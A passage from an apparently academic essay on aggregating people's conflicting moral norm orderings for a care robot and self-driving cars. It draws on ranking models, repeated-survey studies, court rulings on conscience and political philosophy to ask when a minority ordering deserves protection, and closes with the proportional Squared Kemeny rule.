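Indecision can look like persistent disagreement. Suppose 60 per cent of the nurses firmly want the robot to steady the patient, and the other 40 per cent toss a coin because they have no view. The split is again 80/20. On average, a nurse's two answers now differ 20 per cent of the time, which leaves a gap of 0.12 and so suggests a persistent minority, although nobody prefers to respect the refusal. The designer can avoid this mistake by letting people say that they cannot decide. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeated questions and an option to abstain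 together identify the overall preference, the persistent disagreement and the share of undecided answers. They test this only on synthetic data generated from their own model, which checks the theorems but provides no evidence about how people behave.

All of these checks need a record of who gave which answer. A pseudonym is enough, but the designer has to attach it before pooling the data, because nobody can reconstruct it afterwards.

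### Looking for blocs

If each demonstrator has supplied a whole ordering, a bloc may be visible without any repetition. In the Mallows model fitted to the care robot's hundred demonstrators, the ordering of the 80 is at the centre and each further swap is about a quarter as likely as the last. That factor is called the dispersion. The model implies these numbers:

| Swaps from the majority's ordering | Possible orderings | People expected | People observed |
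|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 46 | 80 |
| 1 | 3 | 34 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 14 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.9 | 20 |
| 5 or 6 | 4 | 0.1 | 0 |

The minority's ordering is one of the five at four swaps. Changing the dispersion doesn't repair the fit, because a model with enough error to account for 20 people four swaps away also predicts many people at smaller distances, and the data don't show them. Mistakes should mostly be small, so the empty rows in the middle of the table are as much evidence against noise as the 20 people further down.

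Real blocs have fuzzier edges, because their members make mistakes too. A mixture model allows for this by assuming several central orderings, each with its own share of the people (w) and its own dispersion (φ). With two groups, the probability of an ordering π is

w₁ · P(π | π₁, φ₁) + w₂ · P(π | π₂, φ₂), where w₁ + w₂ = 1.

The usual fitting method, expectation–maximisation, starts from guessed centres, then alternates between calculating how likely each person is to belong to each group and using those probabilities to re-estimate the groups. It is a heuristic and can settle on a poor answer. *Learning Mixtures of Ranking Models* (2014) gave the first efficient algorithm that provably recovers two groups, and Liu and Moitra (2018), in *Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Mallows Models*, extended the guarantee to any fixed number of groups. They also prove lower bounds on how much data any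 method needs as the number of groups grows.

Someone still has to choose the number of groups. An extra group never makes the best fit worse, so analysts use a criterion that charges for complexity. A common one is the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = k · ln n − 2 · ln L,

where k is the number of fitted parameters, n the number of people and L the likelihood. The lowest value wins. In the care robot example, a second group raises ln L from about −189 to about −50, which lowers the BIC by 278, while each extra parameter adds only ln 100, or 4.6. Two groups win easily.

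Real data seldom make the number of groups clear. The documentation for *MSmix* (2024), a software package for clustering rankings, fits one to six groups to a set of rankings and picks three by BIC. In another example, a plot of the distances between rankings suggests two groups, while a different plot shows three. *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (2014) instead looks for an "elbow", the point after which more groups barely reduce the distances within them. *BayesMallows* (2019) applies this method to a set of sushi rankings, calls the result "not clear-cut" and settles on five groups. Missing a sixth group would do little harm in a study of sushi preferences, but a care robot's designer who stops one group too early may merge a minority into the most similar group without ever knowing it existed.

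Small blocs are the most likely to disappear in this way, because noise also produces a few distant orderings. With a single centre and a dispersion of 0.25, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one person in a group of a hundred will have an ordering four or more swaps from the centre, so a bloc of one or two people would not stand out.

Short records cause a similar problem, because a dataset with only a handful of answers per worker cannot support much of a conclusion about any of them. Suppose that a fifth of the nurses hold the minority ordering and that everyone slips on a fifth of the questions, independently each time. A nurse who dissents on one contested pair is as likely to be a majority nurse who slipped (0.8 × 0.2) as a minority nurse who did not (0.2 × 0.8). Each further dissent multiplies the odds that she belongs to the minority by four, so the probability rises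 to 80 per cent after two dissents, 94 per cent after three and 98 per cent after four. If 2 per cent of nurses hold the minority ordering, even four dissents out of four raise the probability only to 84 per cent.

A designer can also check whether one person's answers are consistent with a single ordering. Four norms give six pairwise comparisons, which can be answered in 64 ways. Of these, 24 form an ordering, so a nurse who answered at random would pass more than a third of the time. With six norms, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. The test is therefore weak for the care robot and much stronger for a self-driving car with a long list of rules.

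### Priorities that depend on the scene

This difficulty arises in self-driving research. Chang and colleagues tested their rulebook against the Reasonable Crowd's labels for pairs of simulated drives. The rulebook ranks collisions and other safety-critical matters first, followed in order by compliance with the road layout, making traffic safer, making the car predictable, and precautions against future risks. It chose the same drive as the label 80.9 per cent of the time. They attribute a significant portion of the mismatch to variability in human judgment, because the median annotator agreed with the labels only about 84 per cent of the time.

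That comparison explains only a small part of the shortfall. The 84 per cent figure is how often individual annotators agree with the majority, whereas the test measures how often the rulebook does. A rulebook that always picked the majority's choice would score 100 per cent, however much the annotators disagreed. Their disagreement limits the score only where the vote was so close that other annotators might have reversed it. In the counts that Helou and colleagues published with the dataset, the minority held at least 40 per cent of the vote on about 11 per cent of the pairs. If the labels on all those pairs were coin tosses, a rulebook that got everything else right would lose about 5 points, which would leave some 14 points unexplained.

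Context explains part of the disagreement. When Chang and colleagues let the order of the four lower groups vary between traffic scenarios, the rulebook's match with annotators' preferences rose to almost 86 per cent. In one scenario, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The default rulebook favours an evasive manoeuvre that restores the required distance, but annotators mostly preferred that the car hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem. The tuned rulebook reproduces this preference by ranking predictability above clearance. A more natural explanation seems to be that people excuse a violation that somebody else caused, and Chang and colleagues suggest distinguishing violations by who caused them. Without that distinction, a designer could mistake a shared view about blame for an unusual norm ordering.

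The 5-point gain is probably somewhat inflated. Four groups can be ordered in 24 ways, and each scenario has only about 18 pairs of drives. Picking the best of 24 orders on so few pairs would improve the match a little even if context made no difference. Chang and colleagues also apparently calculated the reported scores on the same pairs they used for tuning.

The wording of a norm can also create apparent dissent. Chang and colleagues changed the rule about staying on the correct side of the road so that it counted only the centre of the car instead of its whole outline. The rulebook's choice then changed on 69 pairs, and the match fell by 2 points. An annotator may agree with every norm and its rank but still seem to disagree, because the formula for a norm does not measure what she means by it.

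### Asking the same person again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often people contradict themselves on a moral question. Participants saw pairs of fictional patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions of 60 pairs each over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, which analysed 52 participants, six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise.

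Three of the six were easy, and participants agreed with one another and with themselves about 99 per cent of the time. On the other three, which were controversial, participants gave their own more usual answer in 86 to 88 per cent of cases.

Boerstler and colleagues emphasise the instability, and they are right to, since most surveys of this kind ask each question once. But their figures also allow a rough comparison of disagreement between and within people. Someone who gives her usual answer with probability s will contradict herself on two askings with probability 2s(1 − s). Averaging this over participants, with the reported means and standard deviations, gives:

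| Controversial pair | Split between the patients | Two different people disagree | One person contradicts herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63/37 | 47% | 20% |
| Second | 53/47 | 50% | 19% |
| Third | 72/28 | 40% | 17% |

By this estimate, between 56 and 61 per cent of the disagreement was persistent. A designer would have been wrong on every one of these pairs to treat all the disagreement as noise or all of it as conviction.

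The instability also seems to come from hesitation over close calls rather than carelessness. Participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (on the most evenly split pair, an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1). They were more consistent when their own fitted weights put the two patients further apart (the correlation was 0.43). When asked to confirm each choice, they changed it less than 2 per cent of the time. A nurse who hesitates in the same way on the stairs may also be expressing a view, that the two norms matter about equally, which a strict ranking cannot record.

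People's orderings may be more stable than one result from Boerstler and colleagues suggests. They trained a model on each session and found that two models of the same person agreed on 80 per cent of all possible pairs, compared with 73 per cent for models of different people. When the team simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without error, the models still agreed only 89 per cent of the time, so much of the inconsistency came from the fitting. The models of different people also drew on all of each person's sessions, which should make them less erratic than single-session models and so raise their agreement.

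*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study by an overlapping team. The 404 people analysed each completed three to five sessions. They changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20 per cent of the time, more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. The researchers also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature of the patients in each session. Answers and fitted models were both relatively stable for 147 participants and both relatively unstable for 153. Another 49 gave relatively stable answers while their models shifted, and 55 gave relatively unstable answers while their models stayed stable.

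People with stable answers tended to rely increasingly on the feature they considered most important. Those with unstable answers but stable models kept weighing many features, and those whose answers and models were both unstable changed their weights considerably. Keswani and colleagues point out that the same drift can have good or bad causes. Someone who uses fewer features in the fifth session than in the first may be tired, or may have learned through practice what she cares about. A designer should ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow those that reflect a clearer view, but the recorded choices look the same in both cases.

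One person's answers can also seem inconsistent because a context variable is missing. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) cites evidence that people are about 75 to 85 per cent consistent in risky choices, and attributes the inconsistency partly to response error and partly to preferences that depend on the person's state. A nurse might put safety first when she is alone on a night shift and refusals first when a colleague is nearby to help. If the designer records the shift with each answer, her seemingly noisy answers may turn out to follow a rule.

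### Reasons and second thoughts

Choices alone do not show why people made them, so some researchers also collect reasons. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this for a language task in which annotators decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. The task does not involve morality, but the design would carry over to moral choices.

1. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose. They could choose several labels for the same item. This produced 1,933 explanations.
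2. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each item, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. Their own explanations were among them.
3. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it stood by their explanation.

In one example, the premise was that a certain newspaper product might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis was that it could cost as much as $5. One annotator marked the hypothesis as following from the premise, but everyone, including that annotator, later rejected the explanation for this label. Another annotator marked it as a contradiction and later rejected their own explanation, although two colleagues accepted it. Both labels are errors under this definition because the annotators who gave them withdrew them.

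Annotators stood by 88.6 per cent of their explanations. Removing the rest raised the agreement between them from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and lowered the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. So some of the disagreement was error, but much of the variety survived. (The items came from a set that earlier researchers had chosen for being contentious, so the error rate may not hold for ordinary data.)

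Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report a stricter filter, which keeps an explanation only if at least two of the other three annotators accept it. This raises agreement to 0.69, but it would be risky for norm orderings because it gives the majority a veto. In the worst case, where nurses accept only reasons that fit their own ordering, a nurse from a minority of 20 per cent would get at least two acceptances from three random colleagues about 10 per cent of the time. Self-review mostly avoids this problem. However, annotators could read everyone's explanations before judging their own, so a lone dissenter may have given in to the others without having made a mistake.

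*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) used the same data to separate the sources of disagreement. Its model makes the probability that a judge accepts an explanation depend on the item, the author, the judge and the pairing of author and judge. Differences between items should dominate if there is one shared truth and some items are hard, whereas if there are schools of thought, certain judges should keep accepting certain authors' explanations. The estimated variances were 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairings and 0.02 for authors.

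Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better than a single shared one, but their evidence for this is weak. The figure for judges mainly reflects how strict each person was. A bloc would appear in the pairings, but these account for only about a tenth of the total and include the four cases in which annotators judged their own work. With four annotators, it is also hard to tell a school of thought from two people who happen to think alike. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that such a pattern does not prove that several views are valid, since people who share a shortcut or the same training would produce it too.

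The study also found that the odds of a label departing from the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on other items, yet the odds that annotators later rejected their own explanation were about a third lower. The first number is less impressive than it looks, because ambiguity was defined partly from the annotations themselves. Even so, a designer who treated distance from the consensus as error would have penalised people most on the items where they were least likely to reject their own explanations.

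For the care robot, a designer could ask each nurse to explain every contested answer in one sentence, then show her the explanation a month later. "She was holding the rail" suggests the nurse judged the risk differently, while "it's her decision" suggests she ordered the norms differently. If the nurse no longer understands her own reason, her original answer was probably a mistake.

### Steady views and wavering ones

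A person who repeats an answer, explains it and stands by it later almost certainly holds the ordering it expresses. That ordering may still have nothing to do with morality. A nurse might always put patients' refusals above their safety because arguing with them is tiring. In the kidney studies, someone who always passed over the more obese patient would have scored as perfectly stable. Someone answering in bad faith could also reverse every answer each time, although she would have to keep inventing reasons.

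Inconsistent answers don't prove that a respondent was careless. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model a person who holds several priorities, each of which has authority for her. In their example, someone must choose between saving a thousand strangers and saving her mother. If a survey forces her to answer, she may choose arbitrarily, and choose differently the next time, even if she paid attention both times.

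Flanigan and Si also describe priorities that apply to a whole policy and cannot be judged one case at a time. A person who wants harm to fall proportionately on different groups needs to know what happens in the other cases before she can judge any one case. Her answers to isolated questions may look erratic even though her view is steady. Flanigan and Si use a formal model and simulations, so they do not show how common such people are. In the simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

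Discarding inconsistent demonstrators is therefore a dangerous way to clean a dataset. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, 47 of the 52 participants changed their answer to at least one repeated pair, so a strict filter would have removed them. A designer would do better to judge consistency separately for each pair of norms. A nurse who wavers between truthfulness and confidentiality may never waver about the stairs, and those answers are then as good as anyone's.

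## When a minority ordering is a protected moral stance

Repeated questions and written reasons can establish that the 20 nurses in the care robot example really do put confidences and refusals first. But a steady view need not be a moral one, so this alone gives them no claim against the majority. The designer still needs to know whether their ordering is a protected stance, meaning a moral view with a claim not to be overridden just because more people disagree.

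Whether a minority ordering is a protected moral stance depends on whether it is a moral view or a taste, whether it lies within the range of views that other people must respect, and whether overriding it wrongs its holders or only disappoints them. An ordering can meet one of these conditions and fail another. A preference for a quiet robot is respectable but only a taste. A racist may hold his ranking as a matter of principle, but other people have no duty to accommodate it. Someone in another city may have a deep and decent conviction about how the robot should treat this patient, yet lose nothing if the robot ignores it.

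### The courts' criteria

Courts have had to draw such lines to decide who may refuse to fight, or sue an employer, on grounds of conscience. In Britain the criteria come from Grainger plc v Nicholson (2009). Mr Nicholson believed that everyone has a moral duty to live in ways that limit climate change, and he had given up flying and renovated his house accordingly. When his employment with Grainger ended in 2008, the company cited redundancy and he alleged discrimination. The law covered any "religious or philosophical belief", so Mr Justice Burton of the Employment Appeal Tribunal had to decide whether a view about climate change could be one. He held that it could. His judgment, which appears in full in Crealectics' *The Need to Mitigate Climate Change Can Be A Legally Protected Philosophical Belief* (2021), sets five conditions:

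1. The person genuinely holds the belief.
2. It is a belief, as opposed to an opinion based on the information available at present.
3. It concerns a weighty and substantial part of human life and behaviour.
4. It has a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance.
5. It is worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity and consistent with the fundamental rights of others.

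Burton took the second condition's contrast between belief and opinion from the case of Mr McClintock, a magistrate who declined to hear cases in which he might have to decide whether a same-sex couple should adopt a child. McClintock found the evidence for such adoptions unconvincing but allowed that further research might change his mind, so he had only an opinion, not an objection of principle. A nurse who lets the patient refuse an arm because "she probably won't fall" also has an opinion, while one who says that the decision belongs to the patient has a belief, as Nicholson did.

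The threshold for protection is fairly low. Burton quoted Lord Nicholls's warning in an earlier case against setting thresholds so high that minority beliefs lose their protection. He also rejected three further limits proposed by Grainger's barrister, so a belief need not belong to a whole system of thought, and it may be political (socialism and free-market capitalism might both qualify) or based on science, as Darwinism is. Nobody else has to share it. But support for a political party would not be enough. A belief in the supremacy of the Jedi Knights would fail at least four of the conditions, and a racist or homophobic philosophy would fail the fifth.

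The main American cases concern conscription. A statute exempted people whose "religious training and belief" made them oppose all war. It defined such belief as belief in a relation to a Supreme Being, and excluded political, sociological or philosophical views and any "merely personal moral code". Daniel Seeger left open whether there was a Supreme Being and professed a religious faith in a purely ethical creed. He won in *United States v. Seeger* (1965), where the US Supreme Court read the statute as covering any sincere and meaningful belief that fills the place in a person's life that God fills for a conventional believer. Draft boards had to decide whether an objector was sincere, but they could not ask whether his belief was true or reject it because they found it incomprehensible.

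Elliott Welsh crossed out the words "my religious training and" on his conscientious objector form. A trial judge sentenced him to three years in prison for refusing induction. In Welsh v. United States (1970), four justices of the US Supreme Court concluded that purely moral beliefs qualify for the exemption if a person holds them with the strength of traditional religious convictions. They excluded people whose beliefs are not deeply held and people whose objection rests solely on policy, pragmatism or expediency. Welsh also thought that the military wasted human and material resources, but having partly political reasons did not disqualify him. Justice Harlan provided the fifth vote because he thought that the statute did require a belief in God and was therefore unconstitutional. The view that the statute made moral conviction sufficient thus lacked a majority.

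The American criteria mostly separate moral views from other kinds of motive. Burton's fifth condition also limits the content of the belief. Neither court had to spend long on whether overriding the belief would harm its holder, because Nicholson had lost his job and Seeger and Welsh faced prison. A demonstrator who compares videos of a robot risks no comparable harm, so a designer who borrows the courts' criteria has to decide separately whether overriding the demonstrator's view would cause harm.

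### Questionnaires about moral commitment

A court can cross-examine one person for a day, but a designer with thousands of demonstrators would need a shorter method. Psychologists have developed two measures that might work.

One test comes from *Protected Values*, in which Baron and Spranca (1997) studied values that people refuse to trade off against others, particularly economic ones. Bartels and Medin give the wording of the question in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?* The question names an action, such as causing the extinction of fish species, and offers three answers: the respondent does not object, finds it acceptable if the benefits are great enough, or finds it unacceptable no matter how great they are. Anyone who picks the last answer has a protected value. For the care robot, the action could be forcing help on a patient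 who has refused it.

As a test of moral standing, this includes too many views and excludes some that should count. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, put 13 situations to 50 students, who gave the absolute answer 57 per cent of the time. Ninety per cent of the students said that a company must never dump its trash in a river, whatever the benefits. An answer this common can hardly identify the views with a special claim to protection. The test also misses moral views that allow exceptions. A nurse who respects refusals but would grab a patient about to fall off a balcony would choose the middle answer.

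The absolute answers are also less absolute than they sound. In another experiment, Baron and Leshner asked people to imagine a benefit that would justify the action. When people did this for half of the items, the share of absolute answers on those items fell from 48 to 34 per cent, while the share on the other half barely changed. Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held", which seems a little harsh given their own counts. Of the 51 protected values they challenged, people kept 34. Of the 33 exceptions people came up with for these values, 20 were trades of like for like, such as losing one species to save several. Someone who ranks the norm against extinctions above everything else can accept that trade without contradiction, because it doesn't sacrifice that norm to a lower one.

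Small risks are a more serious problem for the idea that these values are absolute. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people whether they would approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause illness, death or extinctions:

| Chance of harm, with the benefit certain | Approval where the person claimed a protected value | Approval where the person did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 43% | 86% |
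| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 34% |

The answer is informative, since approval was much lower where people claimed a protected value. But a strict ranking would forbid the wheat however unlikely the harm, so in many of these cases a heavy weight on the value describes the person better.

Knowing that a person has two protected values also doesn't help much in working out which comes first. When people had to choose between cuts to two programmes that they had said should never be cut, in about two-thirds of cases they saw nothing wrong in cutting either one. The designer still has to ask about pairs of norms to learn how a person orders them.

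The evidence that moral commitment leaves a trace in ordinary answers, such as indifference to consequences, is poor. Bartels and Medin gave 74 students the same dilemmas in two formats. Among students who had to name the largest loss they would accept, those with more protected values paid less attention to the numbers (the correlation was −0.57), but among students who answered yes or no to a series of losses, they paid more (0.38). Findings on action and inaction also conflict. Ritov and Baron, in *Protected values and omission bias*, linked protected values to a bias against harmful acts as opposed to harmful omissions, whereas Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, linked them to duties to act.

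For the other, more direct measure, the social psychologist Linda Skitka asks people how far their position on an issue reflects their core moral beliefs and their sense of fundamental right and wrong. A view doesn't have to be absolute to score highly, so the nurse's could, even with her balcony exception. Skitka and her colleagues found that people with strong moral convictions prefer to keep their distance from those who disagree, even after allowing for how extreme, important and certain the attitude is. The rating therefore measures more than strength of opinion. But it records only how a person sees her own view, so someone who wants the robot to neglect foreigners could sincerely give the highest rating.

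### Arguments for protection and the majoritarian reply

Neither questionnaire shows why a moral view should have any claim against a majority. John Rawls's account of reasonable pluralism, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), suggests one argument:

1. People who reason carefully and in good faith reach different moral views, because the evidence is complex, moral concepts are vague and lives differ.
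2. Such disagreement is therefore no sign that anybody is ignorant or selfish.
3. Whoever exercises power over others owes them reasons that they could accept as free and equal persons.
4. On fundamental matters, "most of us rank the norms differently" is not a reason of that kind.

The third premise is the most questionable, because Rawls was writing about the coercive power of the state, mainly its use on constitutional matters and basic justice. A care home is not a state, and a family can in theory choose another home. The argument is stronger when the patient cannot leave, or when one supplier equips every home in the region. Its scope is also limited, because Rawls counted as reasonable only people willing to live with others on fair terms.

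In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what we ourselves have or do, from external preferences, about what other people have or do. Suppose two wards of 50 patients compete for one robot, and every patient votes for her own ward. Ten members of staff, who gain nothing either way, vote for the first ward because the second houses mostly immigrants. The first ward wins by 60 to 50. The patients' interests were evenly balanced, so the staff's opinion that some patients matter less decided the result. Dworkin concluded that counting external preferences denies people equal treatment.

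Applied literally to the care robot, this would exclude all hundred nurses, since each is ranking norms for how someone else is treated, and would leave only the patient's own preference. That seems excessive, because it discards concern for the patient along with contempt for her. A narrower version would exclude only preferences that count some people for less than others. This keeps what is persuasive in the example and still includes both groups of nurses.

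T. M. Scanlon offers a third approach, contractualism, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this view, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. One tests a principle by comparing individuals' objections, and many people's small objections do not add up to a large one. On the stairs, the patient can object to a principle that lets a robot hold her against her will. Each of the 80 nurses can object that the robot departs from her idea of good care, but 80 such objections are no stronger than one. This explains very well why numbers alone should not settle the matter. But contractualism protects the patient and gives no special protection to the 20 nurses, whose objections to losing are as weak as those of the 80. It also has trouble with cases where numbers plainly matter, such as when a robot can prevent either one injury or two, although Scanlon lets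 numbers break ties between equally serious objections.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, recommend contractualist and agreement-based methods for AI. They object that adding up preferences may not track what is normatively acceptable, and that current methods confuse a person's judgment about a particular norm with what she prefers all things considered. That distinction also helps with Dworkin's argument, since a nurse's ranking is better understood as a judgment about what carers owe patients than as a wish about other people's lives. They want many AI systems, each following standards for its social role that the people concerned have negotiated, rather than one system that serves humanity's combined preferences. For a care robot, those people would include patients, relatives and nurses. The proposal is attractive, but the 80 and the 20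 may still disagree about the stairs after negotiating, and the robot would then face the original problem of what to do without agreement.

Jeremy Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* (1999) develops at length an objection to such protection based on equality. If people disagree in good faith, each has the same claim to have her view count. For the 20 to prevail over the 80, each of the 20 would need more than four votes. Calling their view a matter of conscience does not justify the extra votes, because the 80 also have consciences. People disagree just as sincerely about which views deserve protection, so a list of protected views leaves that dispute to whoever writes the list.

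This is a good argument against letting the 20 decide for everybody, but a much weaker one against excusing them from taking part, since a nurse who steps aside takes no one's vote away. It also assumes that an equal vote gives people an equal say, which is doubtful for those who lose every contested pair.

### Four orderings

The criteria are easier to judge when applied to particular cases.

| Ordering | Moral view or taste? | Must others respect it? | Does overriding it wrong its holders? |
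|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's confidences and refusals come first | Moral view | Yes, while the risk is mainly her own | It may wrong the patient; it wrongs a nurse if she has to take part |
| Speed comes before clearance | Usually convenience | Not when others bear the risk | No |
| Harm to outsiders counts for less | Possibly a moral view | No | No |
| A sincere ordering rests on a factual mistake | Depends on whether it survives correction | Only if it survives | Not if the robot merely uses the correct facts |

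The patient-autonomy ordering does well. It concerns bodily integrity and privacy, which are as weighty as anything in the court cases, and it hangs together. Burton's fifth condition causes trouble only in some conflicts. If the patient confides that she is hoarding pills, the danger is to herself, and decent people disagree about whether the robot should keep quiet. If she confides that she means to poison her sister, putting confidences above safety conflicts with the sister's rights. The designer should therefore assess the claim for each kind of conflict, because an ordering can deserve protection on the stairs and lose it where a third person is in danger. (A refusal by somebody too confused to understand it is a different problem, since it may not express her ordering at all.)

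Drivers who rank speed above clearance mostly want to arrive sooner. This resembles the expediency that the justices in *Welsh* excluded, and overriding it delays these drivers by a few minutes. Some may hold a moral view, for instance that a car which brakes for every pedestrian delays an ambulance behind it. But the people given less clearance never agreed to the risk and could reasonably reject a general rule that imposes it. An exception for emergencies would meet the moral concern without moving speed up the ranking. The drivers' interest in arriving on time still counts as an ordinary preference.

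The group that discounts harm to outsiders shows why sincerity is not enough to protect an ordering. Its members may give the same answers each time, offer reasons and refuse every trade. They could satisfy the first four conditions in *Grainger* but would fail the fifth. Even the narrow form of Dworkin's argument excludes their ordering, and an outsider could reasonably reject any principle that made her injury matter less.

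Some partiality is harmless, however. A nurse who attends to her own patients before visitors does so because of her job, and visitors can accept that rule because they have their own carers when they fall ill. Ranking people by nationality has no such rationale. An ordering can express the discount only if the designer writes separate norms for insiders and outsiders. If the care robot's norm S, G ¬injured, covers everybody alike, no ordering of the four norms can express it.

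For the last case, suppose some nurses put refusals above safety because they believe that holding an older person's arm makes her more likely to fall, when the evidence shows the opposite. McClintock's case suggests that this is only an opinion. Yet Nicholson's belief also rested on factual claims, and Burton did not disqualify it for that reason. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Grainger case* (2010) notes that the judgment leaves the relation between beliefs and scientific evidence partly unresolved.

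A designer can do better than the law by giving the nurses the correct figures and asking again, which shows whose ordering depends on the mistake. If some nurses reject the figures, the robot can still combine their priorities with the correct probabilities, because a priority structure and an estimate of risk are separate inputs. This separation fails only for beliefs that no evidence could test. If a patient refuses a blood test because she thinks it would harm her soul, the designer should treat that belief as part of her moral view. The *Seeger* rule against demanding proof makes sense for such beliefs.

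### Who judges, and by whose standards

The team that trains the machine will probably apply these criteria, and the fifth condition gives it a great deal of discretion. If its members share the majority's outlook, they may find the majority's ordering worthy of respect and the minority's strange. The minority, already outweighed when the priority structure was fitted, could then be denied protection as well.

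The Supreme Court decided Seeger's draft case together with that of another objector, Arno Jakobson. A hearing officer had found that Jakobson's claim rested on a personal moral code and also that he was insincere. The appeal board then rejected the claim without saying which ground it relied on. Because the Court of Appeals could not tell, it ordered the charge dismissed. A design team that rejects a minority ordering should therefore record whether it found the ordering insincere, trivial or incompatible with other people's rights. Each finding requires different evidence, and an outside reviewer can check a stated ground.

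The criteria may favour familiar views, as American law on conscientious objection shows. In 1864 Congress exempted only members of denominations whose articles of faith forbade bearing arms. The 1917 statute required membership of a "well-recognized" sect or organisation with a pacifist creed. In 1940 an individual's own religious belief became enough, so people who had become pacifists within churches that allowed war could qualify. Both earlier criteria had excluded sincere objectors because their convictions did not take the expected form.

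*Seeger* and *Grainger* are more generous, but both still measure a belief by comparison with religion. This helps people whose convictions shape their whole lives and who can explain them well. Nicholson could point to his house, his diet and his compost. A nurse whose view about refusals matters only at work has less evidence to offer, though she may hold it just as firmly. Lord Nicholls made allowance for this when he said that people cannot always express their beliefs with cogency or precision. It may therefore be fair to ask for a one-sentence reason, provided that nobody judges it on how well it is expressed.

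Some psychological definitions are narrower than the law. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues quote Philip Tetlock's definition of sacred values, which requires a moral community that treats the value as beyond comparison. A lone dissenter would not meet this definition, although Burton would protect her. The protected-value question doesn't require such a community. Lim and Baron found that religion, race and acculturation to Western culture had no effect on how common protected values were. This is mildly reassuring about the questionnaire, but it doesn't show that reviewers would treat the answers equally. For example, in some families, relatives expect to hear a diagnosis before the patient does and to decide with her or for her. A reviewer who equates dignity with individual choice might dismiss their ordering as disrespectful when it expresses a different idea of care.

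### Refusing to take part and governing others

Seeger won the right not to fight, but the draft continued for others. The justices remarked that an individual's conviction had never overridden the state's on political, sociological and economic judgments about war. Nicholson could seek a remedy for his dismissal, but he had no claim to make Grainger cut its emissions. The legal criteria identify people who should not suffer for their beliefs or have to act against them. A designer who uses the same criteria to choose a robot's priority structure goes much further, by giving those people authority over how the robot treats everyone else.

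In the care home, exemption would mean that a nurse who thinks it wrong to hold a refusing patient does not have to order the robot to do it or help it. This protects the nurse's conscience, but a colleague can take over and the patient still gets held. If the 20 nurses' ordering governed the robot instead, it would never hold a refusing patient, even one who refuses in a temper but would, on reflection, rather have been steadied. In both cases, a group of nurses would be imposing its ordering on someone else's body, so the patient's own ordering may have a better claim to govern the robot.

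The 20 can reasonably demand a justification other than a headcount. "Eighty of your colleagues disagree" does not meet that demand, but "She has fallen twice this month, and another fall would probably kill her" might, even for a nurse who would still decide differently. They can also ask for a way to step aside, but whether that is possible depends on the robot's design. A nurse alone on a night shift has no colleague to call, and a robot that acts at once on a fixed ranking gives her no chance to refuse.

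## Single orderings that give each group a proportional share

A designer who thinks the 20 nurses deserve more than to have their votes counted can still give the robot one fixed ordering that a family can learn in advance. The rule for choosing that ordering has to give each group influence over the result in proportion to its size. Kemeny described such a rule in 1959, alongside the one now named after him, but almost nobody took it up for some sixty years.

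### Squaring the distances

Kemeny's rule adds up people's swap distances from the result. The neglected alternative squares each distance first. Lederer and colleagues call it the Squared Kemeny rule. It picks the ordering ▷ that minimises

Σ R(≻) · swap(≻, ▷)².

Squaring makes one long distance cost more than several short ones, so it is worth moving a short way from many people to get closer to a few who are far off. Kemeny's rule behaves like a median and this one like a mean. In the care robot example, the costs are:

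| Ordering | Swaps from the 80 | Swaps from the 20 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, T, C, R | 0 | 4 | 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 |
| S, C, T, R | 1 | 3 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6 |
| S, C, R, T or C, S, T, R | 2 | 2 | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.0 |
| C, S, R, T | 3 | 1 | 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4 |
| C, R, S, T | 4 | 0 | 0.8 × 16 = 12.8 |

The lowest score is 2.6, so the robot gets the ordering S, C, T, R. The 20 win one of the four contested pairs, so the robot keeps the diagnosis secret when the son asks about it. The 80 win the other three, which concern the hoarded pills, the stairs and the blood pressure.

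Lederer and colleagues call the underlying property two-rankings-proportionality. If the data contain only two orderings, which disagree on d pairs, the combined ordering matches each group's on that group's share of those pairs, rounded to the nearest whole number. Here the minority's share is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which rounds to 1. With so few pairs the rounding is coarse, so any minority between 12.5 and 37.5 per cent would get exactly one pair, and a smaller one would get none.

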